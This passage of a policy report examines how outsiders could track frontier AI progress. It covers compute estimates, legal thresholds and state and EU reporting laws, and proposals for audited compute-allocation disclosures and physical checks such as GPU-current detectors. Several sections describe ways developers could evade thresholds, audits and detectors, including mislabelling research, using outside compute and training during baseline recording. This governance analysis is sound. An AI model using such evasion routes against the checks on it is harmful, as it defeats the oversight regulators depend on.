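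Epoch estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps four million were running. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, shares them with cloud customers and with the systems that recommend videos and advertisements. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly less than half. Google could move hundreds of thousands of chips into AI research without changing any total that outsiders can see.

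Even an exact figure for a company's total compute would not show how fast it is progressing. If all of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents worked on one training run at 35% utilisation, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The size of a training run therefore depends far more on how the company allocates its chips than on how many it has.

### GPT-5 and the figure that forecasters lacked

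Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded, the month after GPT-5 came out, that the model's final training run had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold from one numbered GPT model to the next, so a forecaster who extended this pattern would have expected GPT-5 to be by far its largest run.

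The explanation is post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found that with new methods for reasoning models, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining budget would raise the total from $202 million to $602 million for no greater benefit than tripling the post-training budget. Tripling the post-training budget raises the total to only $206 million, a 2% increase, so anyone who tracked only the total would have seen almost no change.

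The new methods also let a company reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would cut the cost in the illustration to $22 million. Companies cannot keep repeating this saving for long. Epoch cites an estimate that they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training becomes $200 million in eight months, as much as the original pretraining cost. Partly for this reason, Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

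While the final run shrank, OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Both figures are uncertain because Epoch based them on projections published by The Information. The 2024 figure includes $2 billion for research hardware. Epoch reached that amount by doubling one year's share of the cost, $1 billion, on the assumption that OpenAI spreads the cost over two years. If OpenAI spreads it over four years, the 2024 total is $7 billion and the growth falls from 80% to 29%.

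The missing figures could have misled a forecaster twice. Before the release, she would have overestimated the size of the training run. If she then learned its size but not the research total, she might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down, when it was spending more on finding better methods.

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a more recent research figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. After allowing up to $640 million for free users, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. The filing does not divide this amount between training and research, so it could have paid for one very large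 training run or thousands of experiments. The filing also omits Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts and the proportions of the four makes of chip the company uses.

The filing also gives forecasters some warning of future growth. Anthropic links its revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's outstanding orders at roughly $800 billion. Orders show that a company is preparing for more compute, but not how it will use it.

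### What the legal thresholds count

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, both set thresholds for training compute, and developers calculate their own totals. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers compute used for work intended to improve a model before deployment, and the Act's explanatory text gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Neither total includes the failed experiments from which the developer learned how to train the model.

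The next table gives two plans for a hypothetical developer that has 3 × 10^26 FLOP to use in a year. Figures are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Use of compute | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Generating synthetic training data with an older model | 0 | 0.3 |
| Experiments | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Inference for customers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
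| **Training compute, without synthetic data** | **1.3** | **0.9** |
| **Training compute, with synthetic data** | **1.3** | **1.2** |

Both plans pass the EU's threshold many times over. Plan B passes California's only if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, and the state's definition does not mention synthetic data. The developer has the same total compute under both plans, and Plan B may well produce the better model. Epoch AI raises the same difficulty about real models, saying it is unclear whether the compute that trained a larger model should count too when that model generates the data for a smaller one.

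Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine several ways a capable model can stay under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune or enlarge an existing model, train a smaller one on its outputs, or let a model do more computation when it answers. The last method can make a model more capable without changing its training compute figure. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that technical ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes. They want standards that are harder to game and that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. If every operation counts equally, a developer just below a threshold has a reason to skip some safety training.

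A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will, so notice can be due before training begins. If the company in the invented example settled its plan for the 60-day run a month before the start, it would know then that the run would pass 10^25 FLOP, and would have to give notice more than two weeks before training began. If the duty began only when the run passed the threshold, on its seventh day, the company could wait until about day 21. Regulators learn from the notice about one coming run, which is useful, but they do not learn how much compute the company is putting into research.

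That omission would matter if governments tried to slow AI by delaying large training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that research would continue during the delay and better methods would build up unused, a buildup he calls a "software overhang". A forecaster watching only final runs would see little progress until the runs resumed, and then a sudden jump.

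### An audited account of where the compute goes

Lifland wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute and to have outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, published a detailed design for such a system, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on 17 November 2026. They want the reports to support an eventual slowdown, but forecasters could use them even if no slowdown followed.

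The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. A research entry also links to the code, the datasets and any AI agents involved. An inference entry records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training.

The company then measures all its chips in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job, partly with AI and partly by hand. A job counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training, data generation, experiments to find better algorithms and any internal use of AI for these purposes. The company separately estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

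Every two weeks the developer publishes a report, which a third-party auditor verifies. The report gives the resulting shares, the developer's methods and conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean give two invented examples, one for a company that develops AI at full speed and one for a company that has deliberately slowed down.

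| Use | Full speed | Slowed down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer traffic that the company also trains on. Adding it brings the capabilities total to 66% in the first case and 20% in the second.

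A forecaster would need the company's total compute as well as these shares. Suppose a developer cuts capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute while its total capacity quadruples, as OpenAI's did in 2025. It then uses 21% more compute on capabilities than before (4 × 20 / 66 = 1.21), although its published chart shows a large drop. The forecaster would also need the ratios used to convert different chips into a common unit. If a company uses its newest chips for research and counts each as less powerful than it is, the research share will look too small. Outsiders can recalculate the share if the company publishes its ratios.

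The random sample makes crude mislabelling risky. Let m be the share of the sampled category's compute that really goes to capabilities work, and r the chance that a reader recognises such a project from its description. With 30 draws:

P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − m × r)^30

If m is 10% and readers always recognise a mislabelled project, the chance is 96%. If they recognise only one in five, it is 45%. The second case may be more realistic, because the company writes the descriptions and many projects serve both safety and capabilities. Even a reader who recognises a mislabelled project might be unable to prove that the company should have classified it differently.

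Lifland explains that the published shares of compute are reliable only if the auditor confirms that the compute it can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen concede that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under much more pressure to cheat during one. A company that only publishes its shares has less to gain from a false figure than one that must keep capabilities work below a cap.

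They worry most about two loopholes, outside compute and misclassified research, because a developer can use either without lying outright. In the first, work moves to chips the developer does not control. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a version in which another firm uses the developer's public model to generate and grade training data, then sells the data back. In the developer's log, that firm would look like an ordinary customer. Some business customers also forbid the developer to keep their conversations, so an auditor would have no transcripts of them to read. The suggested remedy is for the developer to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Whistleblowers and auditors inside the company would help enforce the promise.

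Misclassification is harder to fix because the boundary between safety and capabilities work is unclear. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capabilities work. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal largely avoids the need for one. It would require companies to publish all results and nearly all code from research that uses the compute they claim for safety, so a company that hid capabilities research there would be funding work for its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The proposal therefore suggests starting with about 5% of compute and expanding to perhaps 25% if the arrangement works.

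Dean and Larsen claim that with stronger auditing, error could stay at about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. How much that error matters depends on whether it is a percentage of all compute or of the reported figure. They suggest capping capabilities work at 15% of compute. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the excess is less than one point. Even with the larger error, an audited figure would help forecasters. Someone who now guesses that a company uses between 30% and 70% of its compute on capabilities has a range whose top is more than twice its bottom. A reported 66%, give or take six points, would narrow that range to between 60% and 72%, with a top only 1.2 times its bottom.

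No company has yet tested the 6% figure. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail. They also want false reports to carry a legal penalty. They would first put the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures or a law with stronger penalties. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half-hour in the first half of 2026.

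### What outsiders can check physically

Large data centres are hard to hide, so an auditor can get some evidence that the company did not supply. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that measuring compute is technically feasible and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work. Satellite images can show buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, from which an analyst can estimate the maximum number of chips a site could run. The images cannot show how many chips are inside, whose work they are doing or whether that work is training.

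Ownership can also mislead analysts about who is using a data centre's compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. The deal would not change how the buildings look from above, so an analyst who identified the site correctly and assigned its chips to its owner would have credited xAI with a large amount of compute that Anthropic was using.

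Chip sales can be used to estimate the world's total compute, but chips start running some time after they are sold. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. Sales records also show who bought the chips, but not who uses them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting it remotely. In April the same analysts had put the share at more than a third, and they have since built a new model of China's compute. Sales records cannot resolve this uncertainty, which affects any forecast that relied on either figure.

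An American rule of 16 November 2026 may improve the records. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The authorities may treat a data centre that will not answer questions about its customers as in violation. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split one large job into several small ones to avoid regulation.

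Physical measurement may reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current supplied to a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, over 23.4 hours. He fitted a detector to the current recorded while the chip was idle or running inference, then tested whether it could detect training that an operator had not declared. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. In a further test, it detected all 188 episodes in which the operator had alternated hidden training with declared inference, after a median delay of three seconds.

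The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is good for one chip, but a million chips with separate detectors would produce over 110,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by acting only when many chips raise an alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands at once. A more serious weakness is that the detector must learn from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector can accept hidden training as normal.

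In an audit of the kind Dean and Larsen propose, measurements of electrical current could show that supposedly idle chips were busy, but not who was using them or for what. Inference for a customer may look the same as inference for a research agent inside the company, and a safety experiment could draw the same current as a capabilities experiment. The auditor would still need the company's records to tell them apart.

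More intrusive checks could close some of these gaps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify many international AI agreements without speculative technology, though verifying some would require large investments in new equipment. This conclusion holds even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, but it is only about what is possible, and much of the equipment does not yet exist.

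### Secrecy and racing

Every additional check may reveal something valuable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this problem to the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections would have reassured both sides but also given them opportunities to spy. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty, although these most needed inspection.

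Research compute is similarly difficult to audit. An auditor can count chips without learning many secrets, but someone has to understand an experiment to decide whether it improves capabilities. The log would also bring together links to a company's code, data and experiments, making it an attractive target for spies.

Competitors need not see everything the auditor sees, which partly answers this objection. The public report would contain broad shares and short project descriptions, revealing far less than the log. War on the Rocks also discusses chips that could use cryptography to prove how an operator had used them without exposing the training process. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, researchers from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend public disclosure as the general rule, with only the most sensitive information reserved for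 government. They argue that outside experts could then model the automation of AI research and publish projections. Lifland considers publication desirable but not strictly necessary for slowing AI down. Without publication, however, an audit would not improve public forecasts.

The other objection is that a company or country that accepts limits will lose to one that doesn't. Reporting compute doesn't limit it, so this objection applies mainly to the caps that might follow. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would shift compute away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a risk threshold. This would postpone the disadvantage of slowing down, but it would require reliable evidence of when the research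 had crossed the threshold, and the company again holds that evidence.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies could slow down and probably keep their lead. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from. The argument depends on how much of China's progress comes from learning from American companies. ChinaTalk accepts that limits on compute would still shrink the US lead.

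Disclosure could affect the race even without a cap. A developer that learns its rival puts 66% of its compute into capabilities might raise its own share to match. Larsen and Dean expect that verified figures would let a company prove it had slowed down, which would make it easier for others to do the same. Both reactions are plausible, but the second requires competitors to believe the audit. An error of six percentage points might be acceptable to a forecaster but too large for a company deciding whether to give up its lead.

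## Mandatory reporting: who must tell what to whom

None of the laws that now bind frontier developers requires an audited account of how they use their compute. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do require other reports, including some about models that the public cannot use. How useful a report is to a forecaster depends on what it contains, when it is made, who receives it, whether the forecaster sees it, and what the company risks by making a false one.

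| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |
| What the company reports about internal models | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | Its safety framework, with an estimate of when it will pass its highest risk tier so far |
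| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the regulator accepts | Regularly | When it adopts or updates the framework |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency and homeland security agency | The AI Office |
| Whether forecasters see it | No | No | Some audit results; probably not the summaries | A summary at most |
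| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The three state laws

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report giving the release date, the intended uses and similar facts. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The report does not have to include training compute or benchmark scores. The duty to publish begins only when outsiders can use the model, so forecasters get the report at the end of the release lag.

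The quarterly summary is the only routine report on models in internal use. It covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. A company that keeps a very capable model under tight control could truthfully report a low risk, so a regulator who reads the summary may not learn how capable the model is.

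The August 2025 version of the bill had a section on publishing these assessments, as Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) records. Late amendments removed them from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The summaries are now exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised account of safety incidents, but the law does not require it to publish anything about internal use.

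SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A true statement can mislead through what it leaves out, so a company that published the lowest of 27 dangerous-capability scores as if it were typical might break this rule. However, the ban doesn't cover silence, or statements about the pace of progress or release dates.

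New York's law is similar to California's, with some differences. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company needs the regulator's agreement to report less often than quarterly, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The New York office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, but California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees.

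From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report, which can include any information the office "deems relevant to frontier model safety" except trade secrets and other protected information. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could therefore publish statistics based on some of what it receives without a new law, but it isn't required to.

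Illinois enacted SB 315 in early July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and the law sets requirements for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Developers send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

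A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, not how good its models are, but it could still help forecasters interpret silence. Suppose a company's published framework promises a certain test every quarter, and an auditor confirms that the company runs it. In the earlier example, where 30% of models are dangerous, outsiders who put the chance of a test at 60% should give a silent company a 52% chance of having a dangerous model. If the audit raises the chance of a test to 95%, that figure rises to 90%. The auditor reveals no test result, but the company loses most of the benefit of staying silent because outsiders are now nearly sure it has a result.

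### Europe's dated estimate

The EU's Code calls for developers to estimate when they will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, which is the information a forecaster would most want. The AI Office sees this estimate in the company's unredacted framework. The public gets a summary of the framework only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company may remove commercially sensitive material from the summary.

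Under the Code, regulators get less detail about models that stay inside a company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the detailed Model Report, which contains test results, is due when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly gets the framework, which the Code calls a high-level description. Kwon and Casper suggest that an internal model might still count as being on the market. The explanatory text of the AI Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and heavy internal use usually involves such a system. No regulator or court has yet tested this reading.

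The Act's penalties are much larger than the American ones. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or 400 times New York's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. "Incomplete" directly covers selective disclosure, but only in answers to these requests.

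A false estimate is harder to punish than a false statement of fact. If a company tells the AI Office that it will reach its next tier in 18 months and reaches it in nine, the error may be honest. To prove otherwise, the Commission would need internal plans showing that the company already expected the earlier date when it filed its estimate.

### What the federal government once asked for

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The reports were to cover the training, the security around the model and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule under which the reports would be quarterly and would include activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20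 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Under that rule, officials would have known about many large training runs before they began. But the companies' answers would have been confidential, so a public forecaster would have gained little. The three state laws have no equivalent, since their reports concern risk assessments, released models and incidents.

No general federal duty has replaced it. As CNA explained in September 2026, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it if the behaviour has not caused a data breach, affected investors or harmed consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive consumers about the safety of their products. A Senate proposal would also have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies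 to disclose more*).

In the meantime, the government relies on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the review framework is secret and that neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. An outsider who hears nothing about a model therefore cannot tell whether its developer declined the review or the review went badly. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra. The voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September adds four layers of control and audit inside each company, according to ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*.

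In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the proposal as giving Washington a closer look. This information matters greatly for forecasts of how fast AI will advance. The requirement would need a common measure, because a figure like Anthropic's R&D Automation Index depends on where the rater draws the line between levels. If each company drew its own line, officials could track each company over time but could not compare companies with one another.

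### Asking about a system nobody knows exists

A duty to answer questions helps only if somebody knows what to ask. Kwon and Casper describe the usual order of enforcement, in which a regulator establishes that an activity falls under the law, demands information about it, checks whether the company has complied and then enforces the rules. When a model is in internal use, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. To show that the law applies, it needs facts such as the model's training compute and what the company does with the model, but it may have no power to demand them until it has done so.

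Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights. That is deeper access than any of the state laws provides, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but only when the model leaves their custody. A company could therefore breach its duty to take part and run a powerful model internally for years without the department finding out.

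New York's registration requirement solves part of the problem. A large developer must file a statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list models, so it would not have revealed a system like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. Regulators can probably already name most of today's frontier developers, so the register will be most useful for identifying newcomers.

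The state laws leave other decisions about internal models to the developer. The developer's framework must cover how it reviews risk before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was big enough to require a disclosure. The next quarterly summary might mention this, but it would not have to include the test data.

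Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. They also consider requiring a company to report once the total compute it uses to run a model passes a threshold. Such a threshold would be harder to evade than a definition of "extensive" use, but it would follow risk less closely. A small model that runs constantly on routine tasks could reach it before a far more capable one that does a few hours of research a day.

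Employees may be the only people who can reveal a system that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. A researcher who knows only that the company has an unpublished result well above the public trend may not be protected, because hiding a good benchmark score isn't necessarily dangerous or illegal.

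Researchers disagree somewhat about how much California can verify. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for checking whether an internal-use summary is accurate. The text of the law supports them on this point, because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no express power to inspect a model or demand the evidence behind a summary.

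The Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It discloses that one of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. Their jobs give them useful knowledge of both sides of the reporting system, but also an interest in its reputation.

### What a more useful report would contain

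The laws require summaries but specify little about their contents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what to report, covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The proposal includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Releasing a model would therefore not end the duty to report on its internal use.

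Their division between public and confidential information is roughly as follows for the facts that matter most to forecasts.

| Fact | For the public | For regulators or trusted third parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation of internal models to released ones | Model family, after a short delay | Model family, at once |
| Compute used to run internal models | Normalised figures or a broad summary | Detailed figures, such as GPU-hours |
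| Work the models do | General kinds of task, such as coding | The specific training pipelines that use them |
| Autonomy | Broad description | How long models work without human direction |

Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report scores on a few public tests of AI research ability. They name RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems. A company would report after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. This schedule would give the company less choice about when to publish, although it could still influence the scores through elicitation. The best models may also be close to the maximum on both tests, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, so the list would need harder tests.

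Another item is the share of internal inference that goes to these models, averaged over the month before publication. Fixing the period prevents a company from picking a favourable week. Forecasters could use the share as a sign of how much a company has started to rely on its own models, but a rising share alone would not show that the work was going faster.

Charnock and colleagues warn that publicly disclosing a large shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own AI research. If even a summary would encourage a race, they suggest that companies instead give the figures to regulators, or to third parties under a non-disclosure agreement. Forecasters would then not see some of the facts that would change their minds most.

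### Getting from the regulator to the forecast

A confidential report does not by itself change a public forecast. If the company in the invented rule reports its 20-hour result to a regulator, the regulator can put the chance of X within a year at 50%. But the panel's forecast stays at 16%, and because the rule depends on that forecast, safeguard Y stays optional even though the state has a report that contradicts the forecast.

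The regulator could publish the result after a fixed delay. Suppose the delay is three months and the company's time horizon has been doubling steadily every four. The figure published today would be 11.9 hours, dated three months ago. Reaching 160 hours from there takes 3.75 doublings, or 15 months, of which three have passed. The forecaster gets 12 months and 50%, as if she had seen the current result. She can correct for the delay because she knows its length, as with the constant release lag discussed earlier.

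The correction fails when the pace of progress changes suddenly. If a new method had doubled the company's time horizon to 40 hours last month, the correct forecast would be 84%, but she would still say 50%. The delay that protects a company's latest breakthrough from competitors also hides it from everyone else.

Normalised figures set a starting level at 1 and report only growth from there. They would help most when a company has been taking longer and longer to release its models. In the earlier example of a growing release lag, they would show that the company's time horizon was doubling every four months, not every eight. The forecaster would then start from the public time horizon of ten hours and put X 16 months away, with a 16% chance within the year. This is much better than her earlier forecast of almost zero, but still far below the 77% that the internal data supports, because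 she still wouldn't know the company's current internal time horizon.

A range gives the level approximately. The next table shows what the same forecaster would conclude from each of three possible ranges for the best internal time horizon.

| Published range | Forecast for X within a year | Whether the 20% trigger takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to 16 hours | 9% to 37% | Unclear |
| 16 to 32 hours | 37% to 75% | Yes |
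| Above or below 11.2 hours | Above or below 20% | Always clear |

The last row puts the boundary at the rule's threshold, so the developer only has to answer yes or no, which would tell competitors very little. But the developer would also know the boundary, and a company whose model has a true time horizon of 12 hours might test it with slightly less effort and report 11. Ranges also discard information that other forecasters may need for other questions.

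Industry totals conceal individual companies' figures only if enough companies contribute. When two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn its rival's exactly. With three, each learns the combined figure for the other two. A regulator could instead publish the highest figure in the industry without naming the company, which would suit a rule that depends on whether any model has X. This would avoid the problem with averages described earlier, but every other developer would learn how far behind the leader it was, which might encourage the racing that Charnock and colleagues fear.

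The annual anonymised incident reports that California and New York must publish are a partial precedent. But a time horizon that doubles every four months increases eightfold in a year, so a regulator that wanted to help forecasters would have to publish more often.

### What listed companies owe investors

Company filings already give forecasters public figures, under laws that aren't specific to AI. The compute spending figures given earlier come from Anthropic's prospectus, and no AI safety law in California, New York or Illinois requires companies to disclose them. But investors can value a company without knowing how it divides its compute between training and research, so the prospectus leaves out that split, which forecasters need.

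In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main anti-fraud rule in securities law merely by staying silent, but can break it by omitting a fact when the omission makes its statements misleading. A listed AI developer that never discusses its unreleased models would therefore not break the rule through that silence alone. If it said that progress had been modest this year while holding a result that showed the opposite, investors might have a case.

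The rule for a prospectus is stricter, because investors can also sue if it omits a material fact that regulations require it to include. Forecasters may therefore learn more from a company's prospectus than from its later reports. Once public, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. The deadline depends on when the company makes that decision, and the rule would not cover an unusually good result in an ordinary capability test.

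Another American rule, Regulation FD, limits private briefings. If a listed company tells stock analysts or shareholders something material, it must generally tell the public too, unless the recipients have agreed to keep it confidential. A listed developer would therefore find it harder to give investors a more exciting account of its next model than it gives the public. It could still show evidence to investors who agree to confidentiality, and private evidence of this kind can undermine honesty in public.

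Securities law can also make companies say less for a time. The quiet period after Anthropic's flotation, for example, may have led it to say less about its perplexity scores. The study of 8-K filings described earlier found that they rarely mentioned safety. Securities filings are most useful for their audited spending figures, which forecasters can compare with a company's other claims. If a developer reported flat research activity to a state regulator while its compute costs grew fivefold, forecasters would have reason to question the report.

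### Objections to reporting

Companies may reasonably complain about the work. Charnock and colleagues accept that difficult tests are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing, but argue that developers already report many of these scores when they release a model, so reporting them every 90 days would not add much work. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. This similarity reduces the burden, and one well-prepared summary could probably serve all three states. The Illinois audit is an extra cost, but only for companies with revenue above $500 million.

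Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit a report. SB 53 lets a company redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle sensitive commercial information, but they acknowledge that a similar system for AI would need secure facilities and skilled staff. A state emergency agency may have neither. Detailed reports would give the agency better evidence than short summaries, but they would also be more attractive to thieves.

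Some critics worry that reporting rules favour established companies, and the federal review framework gives them good reason. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, so large companies know review standards that smaller ones have not seen. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Publication would largely answer the critics' objection, because the advantage comes from the secrecy of the rules rather than from any duty to report.

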